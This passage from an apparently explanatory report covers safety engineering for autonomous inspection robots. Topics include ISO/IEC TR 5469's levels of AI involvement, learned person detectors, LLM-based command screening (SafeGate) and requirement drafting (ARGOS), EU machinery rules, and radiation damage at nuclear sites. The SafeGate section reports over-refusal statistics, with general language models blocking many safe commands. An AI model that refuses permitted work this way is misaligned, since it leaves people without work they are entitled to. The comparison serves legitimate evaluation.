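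*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes tests with deliberate faults on a robot arm for capturing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm in FRET and used both Dafny and runtime monitors. The monitors detected the injected faults. The tests also showed that requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

The researchers also accept that a hardware cut-off could do what their safety program does now. Whisker switches and a relay like those on the pond boat would probably be better for the present requirement, because they have no software to verify. The verified program is mainly preparation for tasks a relay cannot do, such as guiding the robot back to the door along stored waypoints.

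Model checking would be more useful for those duties, because the rules can conflict. Suppose radiation rises above the limit while an obstacle is 4 cm from the robot. One rule requires the robot to leave and another requires it to stay. An exhaustive search would find this conflict before the robot encountered it, and the designers would have to decide which rule takes priority.

A return to the door also needs a deadline, and Mitsch and colleagues proved a formula for one. If the robot is at rest, the time allowed must exceed

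V/A + d/V + V/b + ε,

where V is its travelling speed and d is the distance to the edge of the target area. For a door 10 metres away, a speed of 0.5 m/s and the same acceleration, braking and delay as before, this comes to 0.5 + 20 + 0.25 + 0.1, or about 21 seconds. The target area must be at least 11 cm long so that the robot can stop inside it. The proof assumes a straight, clear path and a robot that already faces the door. A route with several waypoints would need a time limit for each leg and its turn, and a rule for what to do if something blocks the way.

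## Can learned software be part of the safety function?

Most of the safety functions described so far react to contact, distance or speed. These are easy to measure, but a bumper or a laser scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pipe or detect a leaking container. Some engineers therefore want to put learned image recognition inside the safety function, even though the safety function was supposed to guard against mistakes by learned software.

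An inspection robot that has to stop as far from pipes as it does from people can't get close enough to inspect the pipes. With the braking figures used earlier, a robot moving at 0.24 m/s can come within 0.3 metres of a pipe before its scanner stops it. But if anything the scanner detects might be a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the same formula gives a stop zone of about 1.2 metres. With a detector that recognised people, the robot could use the longer distance for them and the shorter one for everything else.

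To detect a leak, the robot has to recognise a damp patch or a stain in an image, because measuring distance doesn't help. Nobody can write down in advance what every such patch looks like.

### Three roles for AI

The main public guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report from January 2024. The Indian edition (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) has the same text. The report provides information but sets no requirements. When it came out, the established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it.

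TR 5469 covers three roles for AI. A safety function can contain AI, such as a learned detector that recognises a person and triggers the stop. A conventional safety function can guard a machine that AI controls, as on the pond boat and the Safe-ROS robot. Engineers can also use AI to develop a safety function, for instance to draft its requirements.

The report then gives an example classification based on how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. The examples in the right-hand column are for a robot.

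| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make its decisions | Camera detector that triggers the stop |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to make its decisions | Network that looks for signs of brake wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that writes the stop program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | Language model that drafts requirements for engineers to review |
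| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Learned navigation that changes how often the robot has to stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Program that sorts photographs after the mission |

A second scale describes how well engineers can justify the technology. Technology is Class I if existing functional safety standards are sufficient, and Class II if they are not but engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk enough. It is Class III if no known methods do so. Parts of a single component can belong to different classes. The code library that does a neural network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

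At levels A to C, Class II technology needs extra requirements chosen for the application, and the report has no solution for Class III. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class. A model at levels A to C must also finish learning before the robot goes into use, while one at level D may keep learning.

Even in a robot with a conventional safety system, a learned controller raises or lowers the demand rate, which TR 5469 gives as an example of level C. A large vision-language-action model is probably Class III, because current tools cannot verify it. Keeping such a model out of the safety system is therefore not enough to justify using it. Its designers have to reach level D, where the safety function is good enough whatever the controller does and however often it makes a stop necessary.

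A simple counter could help with this. Suppose the safety system locks the robot after ten stops in a day and only a person can release it. The controller can then cause at most 3,650 demands a year. With the earlier miss rate of 1 in 10,000, that limits accidents to about 0.37 a year, compared with 4.4 for the robot that stopped five times an hour. This limit is still too high for most purposes, but it holds however the controller behaves.

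Specialists in AI and functional safety are together writing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for the same three roles, for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and BSI describes Part 3 as examples of application. ISO/IEC's project record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, nearly two years after ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project. A committee draft is an early version, so manufacturers do not yet have agreed requirements.

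### The case against

The usual argument against a learned safety function has three premises. One is that nobody can completely specify what the function must do. A scanner's specification might be "detect any object at least 7 centimetres wide within 3 metres", and engineers can test each part of it. A person detector has no equivalent specification, because "person" includes somebody crouching behind a drum, somebody in a hooded protective suit, and an arm reaching round a door. In machine learning, as TR 5469 points out, the choice of training data takes the place of a written specification, so engineers cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement.

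The lack of separate requirements also makes repairs harder. If the detector misses people who are crouching, its developers can retrain it with more pictures of crouching people, but this may change how it responds to people who are standing. The developers then have to repeat all the tests, not just those for crouching.

Another premise is that learned software has no accepted failure rate. Tests can put a statistical limit on a network's errors, but only for inputs that resemble the test data. Measured error rates are also high by the standards of safety equipment. For example, the learned stop monitor built by Sun and colleagues missed about 6 per cent of the unsafe states on a real humanoid. That rate is within the SIL 1 band, but it comes from only five runs, which is far too few to support a SIL 1 claim because the moments within a run closely resemble each other.

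Taking many images of the same person helps less than it would if misses were independent, because the cause of a miss usually lasts longer than one image. A detector might miss a person in 5 per cent of images and take ten images a second. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing that person for a whole second would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. But if 1 person in 200 wears a suit that the detector never recognises, it will miss at least 0.5 per cent of people however many images it takes.

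The last premise is that a network can be confidently wrong about something unfamiliar. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving an incorrect answer with a high confidence score, and that very small changes to an image can alter the result. A safety system that stops the robot only when the score is low gives no protection against these high-confidence errors. A broken scanner is often easier to detect, because it sends either no data or nonsensical readings.

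These premises are not equally strong. The lack of a failure rate is a weaker objection because the standards rely on prescribed methods for ordinary safety software too. Learned software has no agreed set of such methods, though TS 22440 may eventually supply one. Incomplete specification is also a matter of degree, since even a scanner's specification may not mention glass. Confident errors are the hardest objection to answer, because engineers cannot list the unfamiliar inputs that would cause them.

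### What the replies achieve

Restricting where the robot works makes the specification smaller. Suppose a leak detector is used in one store with 4 types of container, 3 levels of lighting, 5 viewing distances and 4 degrees of obstruction, which makes 240 combinations. By the earlier formula, it takes about 300 tests without a failure to support a miss rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so testing every combination this way takes about 72,000 tests. That is a lot of work but possible, especially if some of the images are simulated and the engineers can show that these resemble what the camera sees.

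TR 5469 gives four questions about such data. Does it include every dangerous situation in the hazard analysis? Does it cover the reasonable variations of each one? Are there enough examples, and are they diverse enough? And do the results stay the same when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter? The third and fourth are difficult to answer when the software has to detect people, who vary far more than containers. A site can reduce the variation by requiring everyone to wear a reflective marker, but then a simple sensor could detect the marker instead of learned software, and neither would protect a visitor who forgot to wear one.

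Checks on the input address confident errors. A second program compares each new image with the training data and stops the robot if the image looks unfamiliar. Suppose 2 per cent of demands involve unfamiliar images, and the detector misses 30 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.30 ≈ 1.6 per cent.

If the check recognises 80 per cent of the unfamiliar images, the rate falls to

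0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 1.1 per cent.

The check removes most of the misses caused by unfamiliar images, but it doesn't remove any others. The calculation is also optimistic, because an image that makes the detector fail may also pass the check as familiar. Simple limits, such as limits on brightness, are unlikely to find the gaps in a large set of training images, so the check is often a learned program that needs its own justification.

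Another reply is to use two different channels. TR 5469 suggests separate teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. Two networks trained on the same photographs will probably both fail to recognise a suit that appears in none of them. A network that uses a thermal camera would be a better second channel, because a person's warmth does not depend on the suit's colour, though a heavily insulated suit might hide it. Engineers would have to measure how often both channels miss the same person, because multiplying their separate miss rates would repeat the mistake of assuming that the channels fail independently.

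AMLAS, a method from the University of York, organises this kind of evidence for a single learned component. The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. The method has six stages:

1. Describe the component's role in the system and the surroundings it will work in.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements that engineers can test the model against.
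3. Collect data, and justify that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the model, and explain the choices made.
5. Verify the model on data that the training did not use.
6. Put the model into the complete system and test it there.

Each stage produces evidence and a written argument, and the developers return to an earlier stage if the evidence is too weak. For the inspection robot, the requirement "keep 1.2 metres from people" might become "detect 99 per cent of people within 2 metres, in 0.2 seconds, to within 10 centimetres". AMLAS does not determine whether 99 per cent is enough, but it lets an assessor see why the developers think it is and challenge a particular step.

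### Adding a stop or cancelling one

How strong these replies need to be depends on what happens when the detector is wrong. A leak detector makes the robot stop when it otherwise would not. If it misses 1 leak in 100, the robot carries on in that case as it would have without a detector, so the site is no worse off unless it has cancelled its manual leak checks because the robot has a detector. The detector can be fitted as an extra precaution without being counted in the safety case.

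A detector that distinguishes people from pipes is useful because it lets the robot go closer than 1.2 metres to a pipe without stopping. If it mistakes a person for a pipe, it removes protection that a plain scanner would have given. If the robot meets a person once a week and the detector makes this mistake with 1 person in 100, the robot will come too close to somebody about once every two years. This detector belongs at level A1 and needs the full justification.

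The same benefit may be simpler to get in a nuclear building. If a switch on the door shows that the room is locked, and staff have checked that nobody is inside, everything the scanner detects is an object and the robot can use the shorter distance throughout. The safety claim then depends on a lock and a procedure, which engineers know how to assess.

### Language models that screen tasks

A robot that accepts typed instructions can receive dangerous ones, which a distance sensor cannot recognise. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which screens each command before the robot plans any movement.

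A language model first looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what is known about the person the robot is serving. The system matches each hazard to a human-written template of conditions that prevent it. Fixed rules then determine the outcome. The system rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, and asks a person if important information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise it authorises the task and turns the templates into conditions. It checks the plan against these conditions, then checks them again while the robot works. If the robot breaks a condition, it halts and refuses all further actions.

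The researchers tested the screening stage on a synthetic set of 230 commands, some of them deliberately ambiguous. They compared it with two general language models and two earlier safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands authorised (of 83) | Ambiguous commands referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 | 28% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 | 91% |
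| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 10 | 72% |
| SELP | 26 | 71 | Not possible |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 | Not possible |

SafeGate was the most practical of the five, since it blocked every unsafe command and few safe ones. But both general models also blocked all 100 unsafe commands, which suggests that these were fairly easy to recognise. SafeGate uses GPT-4o, so the structure it adds mainly prevented needless refusals. It was weakest on the ambiguous commands, where the right answer was to ask for more information. It decided about seven in ten of them without asking, while GPT-4o alone did so for fewer than one in ten.

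In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, but a program that refused every task would have scored the same. The trials on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

No failures in 100 commands would not establish a safety integrity level (SIL), although it would support a failure probability of at most 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, which is within the band for SIL 1. The calculation applies only if the test commands are a random sample of the unsafe commands that the robot will receive, and researchers wrote these. A SIL also covers the whole safety function, not just the screening. In addition, the supplier of a language model may update it, and the tests would then have been done on a different product.

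The order of the rules causes another problem. The rules are fixed and easy to inspect, but they act only on the language model's output. If the model misses a hazard, no template applies and no rule blocks the task, so the system authorises it. The Safe-ROS prototype has a similar weakness when its stop message is lost. A stricter gate would authorise only tasks on an approved list, but the robot would lose much of its flexibility.

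### Language models that draft requirements

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model earlier, when engineers write the safety requirements. The program picks out the important parts of an instruction, such as "child" and "delivery", and looks up their physical properties in a rule base that experts compiled. The language model then analyzes how up to three of these might combine to cause harm, and drafts a requirement that takes account of safety standards and the robot's physical limits.

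In one example, a robot carries hot soup near a child. An emergency stop would prevent a collision but could spill the soup on the child. ARGOS therefore produces a requirement that limits how hard the robot may brake while it carries something hot. An engineer who considered the collision and the spill separately could easily miss this interaction.

The requirement also shows why engineers have to review the drafts. At 1 m/s, reducing the braking from 2 to 0.5 m/s² lengthens the braking distance from 0.25 to 1 metre. When the robot carries soup, the new rule is safe only if the stop zone grows by 0.75 metres or the robot moves more slowly.

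Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazardous ones. Human evaluators and another language model rated the results higher than those from a plain language model and from one told to reason step by step about the physics. These ratings measure the quality of the listed hazards but not the share of real hazards missing from the list, which matters more for safety.

This use is still easier to accept than SafeGate, because nothing the model writes reaches the robot until an engineer has approved it. Reviewers can correct a bad requirement but may not notice a missing one. A team would therefore do better to complete its own hazard analysis first and then use the model to look for anything it missed.

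### Conventional sensors are also improving

Part of the demand for learned perception comes from the limits of the laser scanner, which scans only one horizontal plane. New conventional sensors remove some of those limits without having to recognise objects. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* reports that Sonair, an Oslo company, announced certification of its three-dimensional ultrasonic sensor on 30 June 2026. The sensor is suitable for safety functions up to SIL 2 and performance level d. Its assessors used IEC 61496, the standard for devices that detect people without contact, and the sensor also meets IEC 61508 and ISO 13849.

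An ultrasonic sensor sends out sound pulses too high for people to hear and times the echoes. According to Wiley Industry News' *Adar One 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Expands Safety Concepts in Robotics* (2026), the Adar One covers 180 degrees both horizontally and vertically, so it can detect obstacles at different heights, including the overhead pipe that a scanner misses. Like other ultrasonic sensors, it should also detect glass. Loose cloth and foam return weaker echoes, so a site would still need to test the sensor on the materials in its rooms.

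The claim to be the first certified 3D sensor is doubtful. Twenty days earlier, *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), a press release in Vision Systems Design, had announced a certified system that uses light to measure distances in three dimensions. In its own announcement, in All About Industries, Sonair claims only the first certified 3D ultrasonic sensor. It says the sensor forms a layer beneath the robot's cameras and AI software and independently checks whether the space around the robot is clear.

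Such a sensor can be certified because its task of detecting anything of a certain size within a certain volume is easy to state. It is no better than a scanner at telling a person from a pipe, and it cannot detect leaks. An inspection robot could use it to prevent collisions and add a learned leak detector that can only request extra stops.

### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but an outside body must assess six categories. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* describes one of these as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that another category covers machines with such a system built in, and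 that only that system then needs the outside assessment.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before it is sold. Read literally, the term might cover only models that keep learning in use. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a frozen model also counts, because its behaviour evolved during training and is still hard to predict. On that reading, most learned safety components need an outside assessment. Intertek sells such services, so it has an interest in the broader reading, but a manufacturer who wrongly relied on the narrower one would have sold machines without a compulsory assessment.

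Either way, the rule favours keeping learned software out of the safety function. These two categories do not appear to cover a robot with a learned controller and a conventional stop, because the learned part does not ensure safety. They probably do cover a robot whose stop depends on a learned person detector, and assessors may have to judge such detectors before TS 22440 is finished.

The AI Act is a separate EU law with its own rules for high-risk systems, which now apply later than planned. Parliament approved the changes in mid-June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the new date is 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). For AI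 in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is in August 2028. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

Robot manufacturers need to check how the amended Act divides responsibility with the Machinery Regulation. The earlier date may matter to nuclear operators in the EU, because Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity.

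## What do radiation and contamination do to a robot and its safety equipment?

The failure rates used so far for switches, scanners and relays apply to ordinary surroundings. In a nuclear building, radiation gradually damages electronics, thick walls block radio signals, and radioactive dust can make a robot too dangerous to touch. A safety function that works in a warehouse may fail there or leave the robot where nobody can reach it.

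### Accumulated dose and single-event upsets

Engineers measure absorbed radiation in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of material. Most of an inspection robot's dose comes from gamma rays, which pass easily through its casing. For gamma rays, one gray absorbed throughout a person's body corresponds to one sievert, the unit for doses to people.

Gamma rays damage a chip by leaving electric charge trapped in its insulating layers. According to *Radiation Hardened LIDAR Sensor* (2025), a paper from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, transistors may then switch too slowly, leak current, or stick on or off. The damage builds up with the total dose, so a part that tolerates 100 Gy lasts 100 hours at 1 Gy per hour. An identical spare beside it absorbs the same dose and reaches its limit at about the same time. Switching the spare off slows the damage in many chips but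 does not prevent it.

West, Knapp and colleagues (2022), in *Radiation tolerance of a small COTS single board computer for mobile robots*, irradiated five identical computers of a type used in several nuclear robots. The boards failed at 103, 109, 112, 115 and 117 Gy. If a robot carried two of them, the last would fail at 114.5 Gy on average, only 3 per cent above the average for a single board. If the boards instead failed at random at a constant rate, running a second one alongside the first would extend the average life by 50 per cent.

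A constant failure rate λ therefore describes dose damage poorly. For these boards, the probability of failure is close to zero up to about 100 Gy and close to 1 beyond 120 Gy. Proof tests give little warning. Each board sent a message every second and showed no intermittent faults before its current suddenly dropped, so a safety processor could pass a test at 100 Gy and fail a few hours later.

In a single-event upset, one particle, such as a neutron or a proton, deposits enough charge in a chip to change a stored bit. Gamma rays seldom do this, so upsets matter mainly near neutron sources and in space. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) cites an experiment in which protons hit hardware that runs neural networks. The hardware sometimes stopped and sometimes gave wrong outputs without any sign of an error. A watchdog timer would not detect the wrong outputs.

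Duplication works well against upsets because a particle that hits one chip usually misses the other. Suppose each of two processors gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 hours, and the error lasts 0.1 seconds before the software reloads the correct value. If the robot stops whenever their outputs differ, it makes about two needless stops in 1,000 hours. Their errors overlap only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ times per hour.

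### What ordinary parts tolerate

In *A Performance Evaluation of a Notebook PC*, Cho and Jeong (2014) tested laptops as robot controllers. They also give results for the Quince robot, which Japanese engineers adapted for the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant. Boston Dynamics gives a figure for Spot, its four-legged robot.

| Equipment | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small robot computer, five boards | Failed at 103 to 117 Gy | West and colleagues |
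| Ordinary lidars | Start to fail at about 100 Gy | *Radiation Hardened LIDAR Sensor* |
| Quince's camera | Failed at 169 Gy | Cho and Jeong |
| Quince's processor board | Still working at 200 Gy | Cho and Jeong |
| Notebook computer | Failed at about 225 Gy | Cho and Jeong |
| Complete Spot robot | No failure at about 4 Gy, where the test ended | Boston Dynamics |

The manufacturer compares the dose Spot received in testing to 82 years of exposure at a worker's annual limit, but a robot would absorb that dose in 41 hours at 0.1 Gy per hour. The test gives only a lower bound on the dose the robot can tolerate, and the actual limit may be much higher.

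Equipment for work on melted fuel must tolerate far more radiation. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) wants cameras that tolerate at least 100,000 Gy and access equipment that tolerates 1 million Gy. Some cameras have reached their target. The British paper found no portable lidar for doses above 10,000 Gy, so a safety function near melted fuel needs another way to detect obstacles.

How a part fails matters as much as when it fails. The boards that West and colleagues tested lost power. That would stop a robot that needs a permission signal to move, but not one that keeps moving until it receives a stop message, like the Safe-ROS prototype. A transistor that gets stuck in the on state could keep the motors running after a stop command, which is a good reason to cut their power with a mechanical relay.

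Some sensors give wrong readings before they fail completely. *Range-Finding Sensor Degradation in Gamma Radiation Environments* (Diggins, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2015) found that an infrared rangefinder's readings shifted with dose, then shifted again while the sensor was left at room temperature. If such a sensor reads 20 per cent too long, a robot that should stop 50 cm from a wall stops at 42 cm. The operator could detect this error by checking the sensor against a target at a known distance before every mission. A laser rangefinder in the same study failed abruptly at a low dose.

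Gamma rays also produce white specks in camera images. Cho and Jeong counted about 300 specks in each image when a camera exposed to about 2 Gy per hour viewed a dark screen. The specks move from one image to the next, so software can remove many of them by comparing images. A person detector trained only on clean images may still perform worse, even though the camera is not broken.

### Shielding, different parts and a dose budget

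Shielding reduces the dose but soon becomes too heavy. West and colleagues calculated the mass of a tungsten box to shield their computer, which measures less than 7 cm on each side, from gamma rays that come mostly from caesium-137.

| Total dose outside the box | Mass of the box |
|---|---|
| 125 Gy | 0.8 kg |
| 1,000 Gy | 6.25 kg |
| 10,000 Gy | 17.4 kg |

The last box would use nearly all of the 20 kg that a common small research robot can carry. For the more energetic rays of cobalt-60, even the first box would weigh 2.2 kg. Thin sheets provide little protection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Radiation and microcontrollers* describes tests in which 1.3 mm of lead did not protect a microcontroller, but 10 mm helped.

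A metal box cannot fully shield a laser scanner because the scanner's window must stay uncovered. For this reason, Igarashi, Kon and Matsuno (2012), in *Evaluation of sensors for mobile robots based on irradiation experiment*, tested how radiation affects the reliability of four laser sensors as safety devices. Designers can sometimes keep the electronics away from the radiation. The viewing system for the ITER fusion reactor exposes only its motors, position sensors and optics to radiation, but it is a fixed installation, and a mobile version would need a bulky cable.

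Backing up a part with a different design protects better than duplicating it, provided the two differ in the component most vulnerable to radiation. All five boards probably failed because radiation had damaged their voltage converters. Some worked again at a higher supply voltage, so most of their other components had survived. Two computers of different makes could still fail together if they contain the same converter. *The radiation tolerance and development of robotic platforms* (2017), a Manchester thesis, also found that commercial voltage regulators were vulnerable, and that a regulator built from separate components tolerated more radiation under some conditions. Whisker switches and a relay like those on the pond boat contain no semiconductors, so they usually last until the much higher dose at which plastics and seals become brittle.

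Operators can set a dose budget for equipment that will wear out anyway, and replace each part before it reaches its limit. West and colleagues divided their average of 111 Gy by a safety factor of 1.5 to get 74 Gy. They assumed a robot that inspects a waste store for 5 hours a day at 0.1 Gy per hour. At 0.5 Gy a day, the budget lasts 148 working days, or about 30 weeks. If the robot has two processors, replacing one of them halfway through its first budget keeps their doses 37 Gy apart from then on, so they should not reach their limits together.

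If a learned controller chooses the route, days in service aren't enough to estimate the safety system's dose. Halving the distance to a small source roughly quadruples the dose rate, so a controller that moves in for close-up pictures ages the safety system faster. The safety system needs its own dosimeter, mounted beside the most vulnerable part, and a rule for when to leave. In a very strong field, that rule has to reserve part of the dose budget for the return. Cho and Jeong give a dose rate of about 150 Gy per hour inside Fukushima's reactor containments around the time of the accident. At that rate, a 10-minute return uses 25 Gy, so a robot with a budget of 74 Gy must turn back at 49 Gy, after just under 20 minutes.

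### Radio, water and cables

The concrete that absorbs gamma rays also weakens radio signals, and steel doors and tanks block them too. Water weakens them even more, and an ordinary Wi-Fi signal fades within a few tens of centimetres. A surface boat can keep its antenna in the air, but a submerged robot normally needs a cable or a slow acoustic link.

If a watchdog stops the robot whenever the link fails, the robot may stop where it can't receive a signal to restart. It can avoid this by retracing its path to the last place with a good signal, but then it has to move safely without supervision. Operators can also extend the link. Electronic Specifier's *Robotic dogs enter a highly radioactive evaporator cell* describes two Spot robots that set up communication equipment in a cell that nobody had entered for more than 30 years.

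A tether can carry power, data and a separate wire for the emergency stop, so the robot is no longer limited by battery life. A strong tether can also help people pull the robot out. But a tether can snag, and even without snagging it becomes hard to pull round corners. Friction multiplies the tension at each right-angle corner by e^(μπ/2), where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ = 0.4, the factor is about 1.9. A cable that needs a pull of 10 newtons on a straight floor needs about 120 after four corners and 230 after five. A 26 kg robot whose tracks grip with a coefficient of 0.5 can pull with only about 130 newtons, so it would get stuck at the fifth corner.

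The robot Quince needed a cable because it could not receive radio signals inside the reactor buildings. In October 2011 the cable snagged, leaving Quince stranded on the third floor of the Unit 2 building, as Nuclear Engineering International described in August 2012. Its successors carried an automatic winder, which lets a robot lay the cable on the floor behind it instead of dragging the whole length, and collect it on the way back. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Robots to the Rescue* still lists control by cable as a constraint on nuclear robots.

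### When a robot becomes contaminated

Gamma rays do not make a robot radioactive. Contamination is radioactive material, such as dust or liquid, that sticks to the robot's wheels and gets into its joints and fans. *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* (2017) recommends robots that are easy to clean, or have parts that operators can replace or throw away. Wide rubber bumpers and exposed cable bundles are common in safety equipment, but they are poor choices by that standard.

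A moving robot can also spread contamination, which a distance sensor cannot detect. Pryor, Navarro and colleagues (2024) note in *Radiation Surveys in Active Nuclear Facilities with Heterogeneous Collaborative Mobile Robots* that detectors can pick up gamma and beta radiation from some distance. Alpha particles travel only a few centimetres in air, so an alpha detector has to pass close to the floor. If the detector sits 30 cm ahead of the wheels and needs 2 seconds to respond, the robot must stay slightly below 0.15 m/s to stop before its wheels reach the contamination.

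Contamination makes proof tests harder because an engineer can no longer take the safety system to a workbench. Functions that rarely activate, such as ordering the robot to leave when radiation is too high, therefore need tests that the robot can run on site.

### Waiting for rescue

In a warehouse, a robot can stop and wait for a person, but at 0.1 Gy per hour, a person sent to retrieve it would reach Britain's annual limit for radiation workers, 20 millisieverts, in 12 minutes. *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics* (Luckcuck, 2019) reports a concern raised at a workshop that included Britain's nuclear regulator: when a robot fails, people have to return to the hazard it was there to keep them away from. The failure may also have made the place more dangerous.

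A robot's condition gets worse while it waits in a radioactive area. On the inspection schedule above, it absorbs 0.5 Gy a day and then retreats to a place with almost no radiation. If it stops in the store instead, it absorbs 2.4 Gy a day, and a new computer uses up its 74 Gy budget in 31 days. If the site needs six weeks to plan a rescue, a stop that was safe at first may become permanent.

A robot that stops permanently can obstruct other work. In Donaldson's profile of the Manchester engineer, *Professor Barry Lennox*, Lennox warns that a stuck robot could block a passage for years and says this has been a problem at Fukushima. He often drove Lyra, a tracked robot, through a 100-metre duct at the Dounreay site in Scotland, and found the work stressful because of this risk. Lyra completed its survey in 2022, and the site's owner estimated that it had spared people in protective suits about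 2,250 hours of higher-risk work.

Designers can give a nuclear robot a sequence of safe states. After an ordinary fault, it would drive to a shielded spot near the door. If it could not navigate, a person would drive it there by remote control. If its motors had failed, a winch or a second robot would tow it, which requires a towing point and brakes that another machine can release. It would stay where it stopped only as a last resort. The robot still has to stop immediately if a collision is imminent.

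### What happened at Fukushima and Sellafield

In 2024 TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, used a remotely operated telescopic arm to collect a sample of melted fuel from Unit 2. On 17 September operators lost the pictures from both cameras at the end of the arm. TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) gives radiation as a probable cause. Having a second camera did not protect against this failure because it was in the same place as the first.

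The arm could still move, so a repair was possible. TEPCO's *Status of investigation into camera malfunctions during trial fuel debris retrieval* (2024) records that operators withdrew the arm into its enclosure on 25 September. They switched the cameras off and on, then raised the voltage, without success. Workers rehearsed replacing the cameras on a mock-up, wearing cotton gloves under three layers of rubber ones. The retrieval restarted in late October, according to ANS's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024). Japan's industry ministry, METI (2025), lists two samples, from November 2024 and April 2025, which together weigh less than one gram.

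A new robotic arm entered Unit 2 on 2 October 2026. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the arm first has to cut away rails and cables with water jets. The investigation should take about six months.

At Sellafield in England, operators sent in MIRRAX, a Manchester robot that can change shape to pass through a 15 cm opening. *MIRRAX* (2022) describes how a person drove it on a tether while its lidars mapped the room. Afterwards, as planned, the team recovered the lidars and disposed of the rest as low-level radioactive waste. Much of the robot was PVC and 3D-printed parts. Sellafield also weighs the cost of losing drones. In Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024), Amanda Smith of Sellafield points out that caged drones are relatively expensive for contaminated areas from which they may not return.

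None of these robots chose its own route, though robots have done so in easier places. RAIN Hub, a British research programme, reports that a wheeled robot mapped an area at the UK Atomic Energy Authority and then drove itself between waste drums that site staff had put there. Nuclear Engineering International's *Sellafield trials robot swabbing tech* describes a more recent trial at Sellafield, in which the robot Spot took swabs to check surfaces for contamination, a routine job that staff do hundreds of times a day.

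Benjumea and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that robots that monitor nuclear buildings autonomously were still not widely deployed. Lennox says that AI in contaminated places usually does only low-level tasks, such as avoiding obstacles while a person drives. Japan wants to go further, and Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that the government and TEPCO plan to form a consortium by the end of 2026 on AI-controlled robots for Fukushima. The candidates include drones that survey buildings and robot arms that cut up pipes.

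### Where a nuclear site makes safety easier

Zhang notes in *Radiation Tolerance of Robotic Arm* that radiation as extreme as Fukushima's is uncommon in decommissioning, so Fukushima is a poor guide to most nuclear work. In an ordinary waste store, staff can measure the dose rate beforehand, and the operator can use it to calculate how long each part will last. Staff can also map the floor, find the places without a radio signal and add antennas there. Old buildings are harder because some have no up-to-date drawings, and the robot may have to map them first.

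Controlled access is the greatest advantage. The robot can use the shorter stopping distances described earlier when the doors are locked and nobody is inside. Locked doors delay a rescue, but they also let engineers put part of the safety system in the building, where it is easier to shield, power and test than on a robot.

Luckcuck describes two laser-cutting robots designed this way. At the National Nuclear Laboratory, interlocks keep people out while the laser is on or the arm is moving, and the laser can fire only when it points at a reinforced plate. Sellafield's design has a "fuse curtain" that shuts off the power if the laser cuts outside the safe area. For a mobile robot, the equivalent could be a solid barrier across a doorway or a power supply that staff can cut from outside through the tether.

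## What must be shown before an autonomous robot may work on a nuclear site?

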